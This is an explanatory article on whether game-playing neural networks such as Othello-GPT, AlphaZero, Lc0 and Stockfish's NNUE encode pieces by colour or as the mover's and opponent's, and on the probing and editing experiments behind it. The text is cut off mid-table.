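# Mine or yours, black or white: how game-playing networks encode whose piece is on a square

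## What does it mean to encode a board by whose turn it is?

A neural network that plays a two-player board game, or predicts the moves in one, represents the position as numbers that must distinguish one side's pieces from the other's. It can record each piece by its colour, black or white, or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, usually written as "mine" and "yours". Designers of engines in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, build the second form into the input. Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of Othello moves, seems to have learned the same form without anyone building it in. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a simple readout of the network's internal numbers was right 98.6% of the time when classifying squares as mine, yours or empty, and 74.5% of the time when classifying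 them as black, white or empty.

An absolute code records a disc's colour, so the label depends only on the disc. A code that instead records the owner, as "mine" or "yours", is relative because the label also depends on whose turn it is. The player due to move is called the side to move, or the mover.

A row of four squares is enough to show the difference. Suppose it holds a black disc, a white disc, nothing, and another white disc, with Black to move. In Othello, when a player traps enemy discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's color. Black plays on the third square, trapping the white disc on the second, which turns black. Now it is White's turn.

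| Square | Colour before | Label before (Black to move) | Colour after | Label after (White to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | mine | black | yours |
| 2 | white | yours | black | yours |
| 3 | empty | empty | black | yours |
| 4 | white | yours | white | mine |

The discs on squares 1 and 4 changed their relative labels even though they stayed the same colour. The disc on square 2 is the only one that kept its label, because it turned over and its change of colour cancelled the change of turn. Suppose White now has no legal move and has to pass. No disc changes, but all four relative labels flip, to mine, mine, mine, yours.

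The difference is large when the board holds many discs. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, collected 1,000 Othello moves that each flipped exactly one disc and left an average of 25 others unchanged. Such a move changes two squares in the absolute code, the one played and the one flipped, but about 26 in the relative code, the one played and the 25 whose discs kept their colour. As Cao and colleagues point out, those 25 readings change sign from one move to the next because of the labelling, so the change does not reveal anything about the network.

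The two codes are related by a formula. Let c be the colour of a disc, +1 for black and -1 for white. Let s be the side to move, +1 for Black and -1 for White. Let r be ownership, +1 if the disc is the mover's and -1 if it is the opponent's. Then

c = s × r

In the table, square 1 has c = +1 both before the move, when s and r are both +1, and after it, when both are -1. Since s × s is always 1, multiplying both sides of c = s × r by s gives r = s × c. Similarly, s = c × r for any occupied square, so any two of the values determine the third. The formula also holds for an empty square if c and r are both 0, but s can't be determined from them. The blog post *othello gpt 0* (2025) does the conversion in one line of code, which reverses the signs on every second board. Neel Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* treats the same relation as an exclusive-or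 of "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", so the disc is black if exactly one of these is true.

If an experimenter only looks at positions where the same player is to move, s never varies, so c and r are either equal everywhere or opposite everywhere, and no measurement can tell the two codes apart. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) labels chess boards "mine" and "yours" but reads the network only at the full stops in the game record, where it is always White's turn and "mine" therefore always means white.

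Papers also differ on who "me" is. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, use "my" for the colour about to play and "their" for the colour that has just played, and *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* follows the same convention. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, count black discs as mine at "odd timesteps", which is ambiguous because Black moves next at those timesteps if the first move is timestep 0, but has just moved if it is timestep 1. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, also use odd timesteps but state that it is then Black's turn to play. They use the labels CURRENT and OPPONENT and call the view egocentric. The two readings differ only in the sign of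 r, so a readout works equally well under both, but anyone who edits a network by pushing a disc towards "mine" needs to know which applies. From here on, "mine" means the player about to move.

### The rules of the three games

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, play starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of enemy discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs, in any of the eight directions. The enemy discs in between are flanked (officially, "outflanked"), and all flanked discs flip to the player's colour. Every move must flip at least one disc. A player forfeits a turn if, and only if, they have no legal move. The game ends when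 neither player can move, and the colour with more discs wins. Four of the 64 squares start full and each move fills one more, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

As long as the players alternate, Black makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even ones, so you can work out whose turn it is from the parity of the move number (whether it is odd or even). After a forfeit, one colour moves twice in a row, and from then on parity gives the wrong player. Cao and colleagues used game records that don't mark forfeits, so they replayed each game to find out whose turn it was. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a work on solving Othello by computer, avoids the problem by treating a forced pass as the only legal move, so the players always alternate.

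In Go, each point of the grid, usually 19×19, is black, white or empty, and the players take turns placing stones, with Black going first, according to a University of Alberta page on the rules. A player may pass. Players remove surrounded stones from the board, but stones never change colour. Moving first is an advantage, so White usually receives a fixed number of extra points, called komi. In chess, White moves first. There are six kinds of piece, so a relative code has to distinguish "my knight" from "my rook". White's pawns advance only up the board, and Black's only down it.

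A chess piece or Go stone keeps its owner until it leaves the board, but an Othello disc can change owners many times, sometimes because of a move at the far end of a line.

### Colour-swap symmetry and board mirroring

A game has colour-swap symmetry if, in any position, turning every black piece white and every white piece black and giving the turn to the other player leaves the new mover with the same legal moves and prospects as the old one. In the formula, this swap reverses both c and s but leaves r unchanged, so the original and swapped positions have different absolute codes but the same relative code.

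The symmetry is exact in Othello's rules, because the flanking rule refers only to the mover's discs and the opponent's discs. The twin of the row above is white, black, empty, black with White to move. White can play on the third square for the same reason that Black could, and both rows read mine, yours, empty, yours. If we keep the original colours and change only the turn, the row is black, white, empty, white with White to move. As far as this row goes, the third square is no longer legal, because White would flank nothing there. So an absolute board without the turn does not determine which moves are legal, while a relative board does. Hazineh and colleagues give this as their reason for thinking mine and yours the more natural labels for a network that predicts legal moves. It also reveals a small gap in the notation of *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which defines a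 game partly by a rule that maps boards of white, black and empty squares to sets of legal moves. Taken literally, no such rule exists for Othello unless the board also includes the turn or is written relatively.

The value of a finished game also depends on whose turn it is. *Semi-Strongly solved* scores the final position from the mover's side. Black's disc margin keeps its sign if Black is to move and changes sign if White is, which is the same as multiplying it by s.

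The rules of Othello treat a position the same if the disc colours and the player to move are both swapped, but actual games need not contain both versions equally often. Black moves first with four discs on the board, and each move adds one, so without forfeits Black always faces an even number of discs and White an odd number. The swapped version of an ordinary position has the same number of discs but the other player to move, so it can only arise after an odd number of forfeits. The game records a network learns from will therefore seldom include both versions.

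Go's rules for legal moves are symmetric between the two colors. Its scoring would be too, except that White receives extra points, called komi. Suppose the komi is 7.5 and the mover will finish 3 points ahead on the board. The mover then wins by 10.5 as White but loses by 4.5 as Black. The relative board is the same in both cases, so the encoding must also indicate the mover's color.

To get an equivalent chess position with the other side to move, we must reflect the board top to bottom as well as swap the colours and the turn. A white pawn on e2, with White to move, can go to e3 or e4. If we swap only the colours and the turn, it becomes a black pawn on e2, one step from promotion on e1. Reflecting the board as well puts the black pawn on e7, where it can go to e6 or e5. Rotating the board by a half-turn would also make the pawns move in the right direction, but it would move the king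 from the e-file to the d-file, so castling would no longer match.

People often call both operations "flipping the board", but they do different things. Relabelling changes a piece's label, for example from white to mine, without moving the piece. Mirroring moves the contents of e2 to e7 without changing any labels. Othello and Go need only relabelling. A chess program could relabel without mirroring, but it would then have to handle "my pawns" moving up the board on one turn and down it on the next.

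### Reading and editing a network

When a network has only ever received moves, its designers cannot look up whether it encodes pieces as black and white or as mine and yours. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens; for Othello-GPT, each token is one move, such as C4. According to Nanda and colleagues, Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vector of 512 numbers at each position in the sequence. It was trained on games made of random legal moves, which teach it to predict legal play but not good play. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier moves, and then a small network, the MLP, processes each position's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the transformer converts it into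 a probability for every possible next move.

The transformer has separate residual streams for the positions after move 20 and move 21, so it has no single stored board to rewrite at each turn. The objection that the relative code requires 26 changes where 2 would do therefore does not directly apply to it.

A probe is a classifier that an experimenter trains on these vectors after the network is trained and frozen. For each square, a linear probe computes three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one for each possible label, and picks the label with the largest sum. For 64 squares, that takes 192 sets of weights, or 98,304 weights. Each set defines a direction in the space of activations, and the sum measures how far the vector extends in that direction. The experimenter supplies the correct labels, so they must choose between black-or-white and mine-or-yours before training the probe. A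 probe trained on the same activations can score well with one choice of labels and poorly with the other.

A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sums with a small neural network, so it can combine quantities in ways that a linear probe cannot, including the multiplication in c = s × r. But in the extreme case that Nanda's post describes, a probe could be so capable that it extracts the list of moves and works out the board from scratch. Its success would then show only that the network represents the moves. Success with a linear probe is better evidence that the network has computed the board itself.

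Even then, a probe shows only a correlation, and the network might never use the information. To test whether it does, experimenters change the residual stream mid-run and see whether the predicted moves change to match. In the simplest version, which Lee and colleagues write as h + αw, experimenters take the probe's direction for the label they want, scaled to length 1 (w), and add a multiple α of it to the stream h. In the four-square row, Black may play on the third square because the second is "yours" and the first is "mine". If the second square is pushed towards "mine", a network that relies on this code should stop predicting that move, even though the list of moves it received has not changed. The usual score counts errors against the altered board, including both legal moves the network misses and illegal ones it predicts.

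## How do game engines present the board to their networks?

A game engine's designers choose its input format, so nobody needs a probe to find out which code the network receives. Most modern engines use the relative code (mine or yours). They differ in how they supply information that a relative board leaves out, such as komi in Go, and in what they switch to the current player's perspective besides the pieces.

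Early networks did not all make the same choice. TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, had separate inputs for White's and Black's checkers on each point and two more for whose turn it was, which is an absolute code with a turn flag. In 1994 Nicol Schraudolph, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski trained a Go network that also kept absolute colours, with +1 for a black stone and -1 for a white one, but they built colour-swap symmetry into its arithmetic. Reversing the sign of every input, including a constant one that changed sign with the turn, exactly reversed the sign of the predicted score. The relative code was in place by the time of the first AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Google's *features.py* (2018), part of the open-source Go engine Minigo, includes features from that older program, and the first three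 planes mark the mover's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. (An input plane is a board-shaped grid of numbers, for example with a 1 wherever the mover has a stone and a 0 everywhere else.)

### Go: two sets of stones and a plane for komi

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 from self-play alone, gives its network 17 planes of 19×19 points.

| Planes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 8 | The mover's stones, now and at the seven previous time-steps |
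| 8 | The opponent's stones at the same eight time-steps |
| 1 | All 1s if Black is to move, all 0s if White is |

AlphaGo Zero's input includes the history because Go forbids repeated positions, and the current stones do not show which positions have already occurred. It includes the colour plane because the stones do not show whether the player to move receives or gives the komi.

The designers counted colour-swap symmetry among the few pieces of Go knowledge they had given the program, and they used it differently from the board's other symmetries. A Go board can be rotated or reflected into eight equivalent versions. The designers trained the network on these versions and had the search pick one at random for each evaluation, so the network still had to learn that they were equivalent. A position and its colour-swapped counterpart produce the same 16 stone planes, so the only difference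 between them that the network had to learn was the effect of komi.

Minigo's code makes the conversion by comparing each stone's color with the player to move. It stores both as 1 for Black and -1 for White. A point gets a 1 in the mover's plane if the two numbers are equal, and a 1 in the opponent's plane if one is the negative of the other. In the notation of the previous section, a stone is mine when c = s. The code compares all eight boards with the *current* player to move, so when it is Black's turn, every black stone in the history is "mine", including on the boards where White was to move. Early in a game, when there are fewer than eight boards to show, AlphaGo Zero fills the missing planes with zeros, while Minigo repeats the oldest board.

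KataGo, a later open-source Go engine, has no colour plane in its original format. Its network receives 22 planes and 14 numbers that describe the whole game. Two of the planes mark the mover's and the opponent's stones, and another two mark territory already safe for one side or the other. One of the 14 numbers is the komi divided by 15, from the mover's side. With a komi of 7.5, the number is +0.5 when White is to move and -0.5 when Black is. The network therefore receives the komi's effect on the mover directly and does not have to infer it from a colour. Colour alone would not determine how many points the mover gains or loses, because KataGo's self-play games use many different komi values.

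In engines with a fixed komi, the colour plane also indicates whether the mover gives or receives komi. Leela Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaGo Zero, has a pair of planes for the mover's colour, and some users have set them to fractions to imitate a smaller komi. Leela Zero never trained on fractions, and the resulting evaluations ranged from fairly reasonable to nonsensical, depending on the network.

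### Chess: turning the board as well

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, carried the format over to chess, where it grew to 119 planes. Each position takes 14: six for the mover's pieces, one per type, six for the opponent's, and two that record whether the position has occurred before. Eight positions make 112 planes. The other seven each hold one value across the whole board:

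- the mover's colour
- the total move count
- the mover's castling rights, queenside and kingside (two planes)
- the opponent's castling rights (two planes)
- the number of moves without progress, for the fifty-move rule

Silver and colleagues label the two sets of pieces P1 and P2, for the current player and the opponent, not White and Black. AlphaZero still has a colour plane in chess, although chess has no komi. A perfect player would not need this plane, because chess is symmetric under a swap of colours.

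AlphaZero also orients the board to the current player, but its published descriptions don't specify whether that means a half-turn or a top-to-bottom reflection, so programmers who tried to reproduce it had to choose. On a computer chess forum, jackd (2019), in *A0 subtlety*, asked whether Black's knight move from g8 to f6 should become b1 to c3, as it would under a half-turn. Daniel Shawul replied that in Shawul's own program the move becomes g1 to f3, which is a reflection and keeps the kings on the e-file.

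Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine that began as a recreation of AlphaZero. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the standard input as 112 planes and says the engine has supported more flexible formats since version 0.32. The engine's own board is also relative. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it stores "own" and "opponent" pieces and a flag for whether the board is flipped, so most of the conversion happens before the network is involved.

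Lc0 later replaced its convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the board, with transformers, but kept the relative input. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a version in which the board still flips with the side to move, but the network receives 64 tokens, one per square, instead of a stack of planes. Each token is a list of 112 numbers covering the piece on that square in the last eight positions and some facts about the whole game.

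### One position with Black to move

An opening position shows how much has to change together. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 Nf6 4. O-O, it is Black's turn. White has just castled, and Black still has the right to castle on either side. Black often replies by capturing the pawn on e4 with the knight on f6.

lczerolens, a Python library for studying Lc0's networks, contains code for the 112-plane format. The table follows that code, which numbers the planes from 0.

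| Item | On the real board | For the network |
|---|---|---|
| Mover's pawns (plane 0) | a7, b7, c7, d7, e5, f7, g7, h7 | a2, b2, c2, d2, e4, f2, g2, h2 |
| Mover's knights (plane 1) | c6, f6 | c3, f3 |
| Mover's king (plane 5) | e8 | e1 |
| Opponent's bishops (plane 8) | b5, c1 | b4, c8 |
| Opponent's king (plane 11) | g1 | g8 |
| Opponent's king one move earlier (plane 24) | e1 | e8 |
| Castling rights (planes 104 to 107) | Black: both; White: neither | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
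| Colour (plane 108) | Black to move | 1 |
| Black's capture on e4 | f6 to e4 | f3 to e5 |

When Black is to move, every piece keeps its file but changes its rank, from 8 to 1, 7 to 2 and so on. Black's pieces also go in the planes that hold White's pieces on White's turn. The example position in the library's tutorial *Encode Boards* has Black to move, so the plane labelled "our rooks" holds Black's rooks.

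**History.** Seven half-moves have been played, counting each player's move separately, so the game's eight positions fill the eight sets of piece planes. White was to move in four of them, but the code writes all eight from Black's viewpoint, so White's king appears on e8 in plane 24 and on g8 in plane 11, like a black king that has castled. Shawul gives the same rule for AlphaZero's history in *A0 subtlety*.

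Another programmer in that thread, Christopher Whittington, asked whether it would matter if each old position kept the orientation of whoever was to move then. Shawul thought the network's task would become a little harder, since it would have to learn to turn alternate boards back. Whittington suggested that turning alternate planes upside down would misalign them for a convolutional filter, which combines the same small patch of every plane. The corner around a1 in one plane would line up with the corner around a8 in the next. Nobody in the thread tested this, and Shawul and a third programmer, Álvaro Begué, doubted that history mattered much.

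The code lists the mover's two castling rights before the opponent's. If White's rights always came first, the four values would be 0, 0, 1, 1, and the network would need to know the mover's colour to tell whose rights they were. The reflection doesn't change the files, so kingside castling remains kingside.

An Lc0 network gives a probability for every possible move, in the turned coordinates. If the most probable move is f3 to e5, the program must convert it to f6 to e4 before playing it. Forgetting this step would be easy to miss here, because the real f3 holds White's knight, which can capture on e5. A reply to Balaz (2020) in *Input planes for neural network*, on an Lc0 forum, describes reflecting the position and swapping its colours before passing it to the network, then flipping the move probabilities back.

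Lc0's networks also estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss for the player to move. The engine can subtract the chance of a loss from the chance of a win to get a single number, Q. If the chances here were 30%, 50% and 20%, Q would be +0.1. A Q of +0.1 favours whichever player is to move, which here is Black. As with the disc margin in Othello, multiplying by s gives the value from Black's side. The engine's search must constantly account for whose turn it is. After Black's capture, White is to move, so Q is from White's side, and the program must reverse its sign before using it to compare Black's options.

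### NNUE: two viewpoints kept side by side

Stockfish, the strongest of the traditional chess engines, uses a different kind of network called NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network". The design came from computer shogi, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced in August 2020. Stockfish examines a huge number of positions on ordinary processors, and each usually differs from the one before by a single move. NNUE saves time by keeping the result of its first layer and updating it after each move instead of recomputing it from scratch.

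A relative code needs many changes at each turn. This was no obstacle for Othello-GPT, but it is a problem for NNUE, which stores a summary of the board and depends on that summary changing little between turns.

The solution is to keep two summaries, one with White as "me" and one with Black as "me", whoever is to move. In the layout of Stockfish's first such network, HalfKP, each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f6". The Chess Programming Wiki gives the count for each viewpoint as

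64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024

Each input combines one of 64 squares for that viewpoint's king, one of 64 squares for another piece, and one of ten kinds of piece, five mine and five yours. The extra 1 is left over from shogi, where players can put captured pieces back on the board. At the start of a game, only 30 inputs are switched on for each viewpoint, one for each piece other than the kings. Each active input contributes a list of 256 weights, and the sum of these lists is the summary, which programmers call the accumulator.

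When White plays e2 to e4, one input turns off and another turns on in each viewpoint. The program updates each viewpoint's sum by subtracting one list of weights and adding another, instead of adding up 30 lists again. Only a king move forces the program to rebuild a sum, because every input in that king's viewpoint includes the king's square.

The turn enters only afterwards. If w is the summary from White's viewpoint and b the one from Black's, the next layer receives

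(w, b) if White is to move, and (b, w) if Black is to move

so the mover's summary always comes first. Kelsey, in *How to understand 'perspective' in NNUE nets?*, quotes this step from the example code for Stockfish's trainer, where the same first-layer weights produce both summaries. Answering another programmer who had expected the two halves to be "mover" and "opponent" from the start, syzygy (2020), in *NNUE Question*, explained that the incremental part works with White and Black halves, and that the flip happens when the program passes them on to the next layer.

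In our opening position, a conventional relative input would change for all 32 pieces when White castles and the turn passes to Black. NNUE instead updates each summary for the castling move and then swaps the two. Both summaries are still relative, since each sorts the pieces into "mine" and "yours". But the player who counts as "me" never changes within a summary, so the updates stay small.

HalfKP also needs both halves to locate both kings, because each half includes its own side's king but leaves out the opponent's.

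HalfKP, which came to chess from shogi, rotates the board 180 degrees for Black's viewpoint. This suits shogi, where both players start with the rook on their own right, but in chess it puts Black's king on a different file from White's. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the later HalfKA layout flips the board vertically instead. Stockfish was already very strong with the rotation, so a network can evidently play well despite an imperfect match between the two sides.

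Stockfish's network has fewer inputs and outputs to flip than Lc0's. According to *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021), it receives no information about castling rights or whether a pawn has just moved two squares. It outputs a single score for the player about to move, rather than moves, and Stockfish then adjusts that score for things such as the fifty-move rule.

### Networks that keep black and white

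The alternative is to leave the board as it is and tell the network whose turn it is. The standard text notation for chess positions, FEN, works like this. It lists the board from the eighth rank down to the first, with capital letters for White's pieces, small letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares. In FEN, the opening position above is

`r1bqkb1r/pppp1ppp/2n2n2/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQ1RK1 b kq - 5 4`

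The "b" after the board means Black is to move. The letters "kq" mean Black can castle on either side, and the rest records en passant captures and move counts.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers on this notation, written out to a fixed length of 77 tokens, with 64 for the squares, one for the turn, and 12 for everything else. The moves are absolute too, so Black's capture is f6e4. The training targets, however, came from Stockfish's estimates of the mover's chance of winning. One version of their player evaluates the position after each legal move and chooses the move with the lowest value, because that value is for the opponent, who moves next.

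These networks therefore receive an absolute board but have to produce a relative value, so they need to combine the turn token with the pieces somewhere along the way. They also have to learn separately about positions that Lc0's format would make nearly identical. The colour-swapped, reflected twin of the position above has the FEN

`rnbq1rk1/pppp1ppp/5n2/4p3/1b2P3/2N2N2/PPPP1PPP/R1BQKB1R w KQ - 5 4`

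In Lc0's format, with matching histories, the two inputs would differ only in the colour plane.

The absolute input still allowed strong play. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess without searching ahead. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level.

General game-playing systems have a practical reason to prefer the absolute form. To turn the board to face the player to move, they would need to know, for each game, which reflection or rotation exchanges the two sides, if there is one. Some games have more than two players, or boards that look different from each side. In *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) connected a self-play training program to Ludii, which had more than 500 games at the time, and wrote one function to build the input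 for all of them. It makes a plane for each type of piece and one for each player, and fills a player's plane with 1s when it is that player's turn. In Hex, where the second player may take over the first player's position, these turn planes follow the player rather than the colour, so if red is to move after such a swap, player two's plane is filled with 1s.

A summary of an engine's input often doesn't show whether the engine encodes pieces by colour or by mover and opponent. Lc0's primer describes AlphaZero's piece planes as six for each colour, giving "white pawn" and "black pawn" as examples, although AlphaZero sorts its planes by mover and opponent. The Chess Programming Wiki describes the input of Maia, a network that predicts human moves, as 12 planes for pieces, four for castling and one for whether the active player is White. That description would fit either encoding, since an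 engine that sorts pieces by mover and opponent may also have a colour plane.

### Does the flip make an engine stronger?

The published figures do not isolate the effect of flipping the board. The closest evidence is a general statement by Silver and colleagues that AlphaZero's training worked robustly with many reasonable representations, but they give no numbers and do not say whether an unflipped board was among them. For the output, they report that replacing the structured planes for chess and shogi moves with a flat list gave almost the same final result, but training was slightly slower.

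The one controlled test of viewpoints compared using one viewpoint with using both, so it doesn't show whether labelling pieces as mine or yours works better than labelling them as black or white. Kelsey had asked on a forum why an NNUE network should receive both players' viewpoints. In the simpler network Kelsey was writing, which has one input for each combination of piece and square, either viewpoint already contains every piece on the board. Jamie Whiting then trained two networks that were the same except that one used a single viewpoint and the other used both. Over 1,004 games, the network with both viewpoints won 435, drew 387 and lost 182. It scored about 63% of the available points, a lead of 89.5 Elo points, give or take 15. Whiting had not expected such a large gap.

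Neither network uses a fixed black-and-white board, so the 89.5 points measure the gain from adding the opponent's viewpoint to the mover's, not from flipping the board. Some of the gain may also come from size, because the network with two viewpoints passes 512 numbers to its output layer and the other passes 256.

Comparing whole engines is less informative. Monroe and Chalmers played their largest transformer, which uses the flipped board, against Ruoss and colleagues' largest, which uses FEN. Choosing moves directly from its move probabilities, Monroe and Chalmers' network reached 2347 Elo against 2299, with about a thirtieth of the computation. This result doesn't show whether the flip helped, because almost everything else differed too. Monroe and Chalmers trained on 500 million games that an earlier version of the engine played against itself, while Ruoss and colleagues trained on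 positions from 10 million human games. Monroe and Chalmers' network also receives the last seven positions and has a more flexible way of representing how squares relate to one another.

Monroe and Chalmers tested that last feature separately in a small network. The network predicted the right move in 59.3% of positions with the feature, and in 57.4% with the simplest alternative. Ruoss and colleagues ran similar tests on their training target, loss function, network depth and several other choices. Neither group reports training the same network with and without the flip.

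The case for flipping therefore rests more on argument than on measurement. The usual argument, found in the model card of *sable chess net*, is that one set of weights can learn a single function of "my position" instead of separate ones for White and Black. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much strength a network would lose without the flip and whether enough training would make up the difference.

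A direct test would train two copies of a network on the same games for the same time, one with an absolute board and a turn flag and the other with a relative board. In chess, a third copy could have relabelled pieces on an unmirrored board, to separate the effect of relabelling from that of mirroring. A fourth could keep the absolute board but also train on the colour-swapped twin of every position, as AlphaGo Zero did with rotations. If the fourth copy performed as well as the relative one, the main benefit of the flip would be to save training data.

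## How was the mine-or-yours code found in Othello models?

AlphaZero and Lc0 get the relative code from their programmers, but Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves. The researchers who trained it looked for a representation of the board as black and white discs, and they could read one accurately only with a nonlinear probe. Neel Nanda found the relative code in early 2023 while trying to work out what one neuron was doing.

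### A board that seemed to be nonlinear

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network that learns to continue sequences learns only statistical regularities or also builds a model of the process behind them. Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues had already found that a transformer trained on lists of chess moves predicts legal moves very accurately, but they had not examined how it represents the board. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than chess's, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise.

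Li and colleagues trained two versions of the same network, one on 20 million games of random legal moves and the other on about 112,000 championship games between people. The version trained on random games made an illegal move its first choice 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they retrained it without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%.

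They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong, from the best layer to the worst.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 to 28.9 | 25.4 to 26.4 |
| Trained on human games | 23.6 to 24.3 | 9.4 to 12.8 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 to 23.1 | 1.7 to 11.3 |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes do better even on an untrained network, because its activations retain some record of the moves. Training the network on random games lowered the best linear probe's error only from 26.7% to 20.4%, while the nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer. On the untrained network, the nonlinear probe did hardly better than the linear one, which is evidence that it wasn't working out the board from the moves by itself.

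To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked one square and adjusted the activations in small steps, by gradient descent, until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. Later layers also draw on earlier positions in the sequence, which the edit does not change, so editing one layer was unlikely to be enough. They therefore repeated the adjustment at every layer from a chosen one to the last. On 1,000 test boards, the network's predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors when compared with the altered board, against 2.68 without the edit.

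Another 1,000 tests used altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. If the network had stored only sequences of moves, it would have had none to use for these boards, since no legal sequence leads to them. Another version of the paper used a different scoring rule and reported averages of 0.22 and 0.18. It also reported that edits based on the *linear* black-and-white probes left more errors than making no edit, a result that later turned out to be important.

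Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This conflicted with a common assumption in interpretability research that a network stores each feature as a direction in its activations, so that the next layer can extract the feature with a weighted sum. According to Nanda's post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing some computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

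### A neuron that swapped colours every other move

Nanda got the core results in about 20 hours. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0 (in his notation the letter gives the row and the number gives the column, counted from 0). This changed C0 from a legal next move to an illegal one. He then ran the network on the changed game while copying in the activations of single neurons from the original game, to see which would restore the prediction of C0. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 recovered 75% of the difference by itself.

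To find out what the neuron responded to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 1% of positions in which the neuron was most active. Within a game it tended to be active on alternate moves, odd in some games and even in others. Some of the positions had a white disc on D1 and a black one on E2, and others had the reverse. When he averaged the boards after swapping the colours on every other move, he found a single pattern, with the opponent's disc on D1 and the mover's on E2. These squares lie on a diagonal with C0, so if C0 is empty, the mover can legally play there because the new disc would trap the one on D1.

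In the absolute code, the neuron has to be described in two cases: white on D1 and black on E2 if Black is to move, or black on D1 and white on E2 if White is. In the relative code, "yours on D1, mine on E2" covers both. Nanda at first calls the two sides the "next" and "previous" player in the post's research notes, and credits Olah with the simpler terms "mine" and "theirs".

The diagonal pattern was present for nearly all of the neuron's highest activations, but it was also present in many positions where the activation was negative, so the neuron must depend on something else as well. Nanda checked a few other neurons and found some that also looked easy to interpret only in the relative code. Nanda then decided to try a new probe instead of studying neurons further.

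### Training a probe on one player's turns

Nanda guessed that linear probes had failed because Othello is played in turns. If the network's labels reversed on every move, a probe trained on all moves would get contradictory examples of what "black" looks like. So he trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move. Both probes still classified each square as black, white or empty.

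The probes read the residual stream after layer 6 and were trained on four million random games. Nanda had removed games that contained a pass, so whether the move number was odd or even always showed whose turn it was. He also left out the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaved oddly. This made the task somewhat easier than the one Li and colleagues had set.

Both probes were almost perfect. Because each covered only one player's turns, this showed only that a linear probe could find the discs when it didn't have to cover both players' turns, not which code the network used.

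Nanda could tell the codes apart by taking the probe trained on Black's turns and applying it to White's. There were three possible outcomes:

- If the network used an absolute code, the direction for "black" would still mean black, and the probe would work as it was.
- If it used a relative code, the same direction would now pick out White's discs, and the probe would work only after swapping its two colour answers.
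- If it used unrelated directions on the two players' turns, the probe would fail either way.

After the swap, the probe transferred fairly well in a test on 100 games, although it was less accurate in the corners. This may be partly because corners are empty for most of a typical game, so a probe sees few discs there to learn from. The directions showed the same pattern. For each square, Nanda subtracted the probe's direction for white from its direction for black, and the result on Black's turns was nearly the negative of the result on White's.

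Nanda also tried a few edits, reversing the activation after layer 4 along the "mine or theirs" direction for one square and looking at the predictions. The first attempt worked, but others needed a larger change or an edit at layer 3 instead. In an unedited game, legal moves had log probabilities of around -2, or about 1 in 7, and illegal ones around -11, or about 1 in 60,000. After an edit, newly legal moves became much more probable, but usually remained less probable than ordinary legal moves. In his post, Nanda calls these case studies the weakest part of the work and leaves a systematic test for later.

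### The two codes compared layer by layer

Nanda and colleagues carried out that test later in 2023. Andrew Lee ran the experiments, and the third author, Wattenberg, had expected the network to encode the board nonlinearly. They used the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games and released. This time they trained a single probe at each layer on both players' turns, with labels that changed with the turn. They used 3.5 million games for training, although about 100,000 samples turned out to be enough, and tested the probes on 1,000 separate games.

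The table gives their accuracy in percent at eight successive stages of the network, numbered as in the paper.

| Stage | Linear: black, white, empty | Nonlinear: black, white, empty | Linear: mine, yours, empty | Linear, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 | 35.1 |
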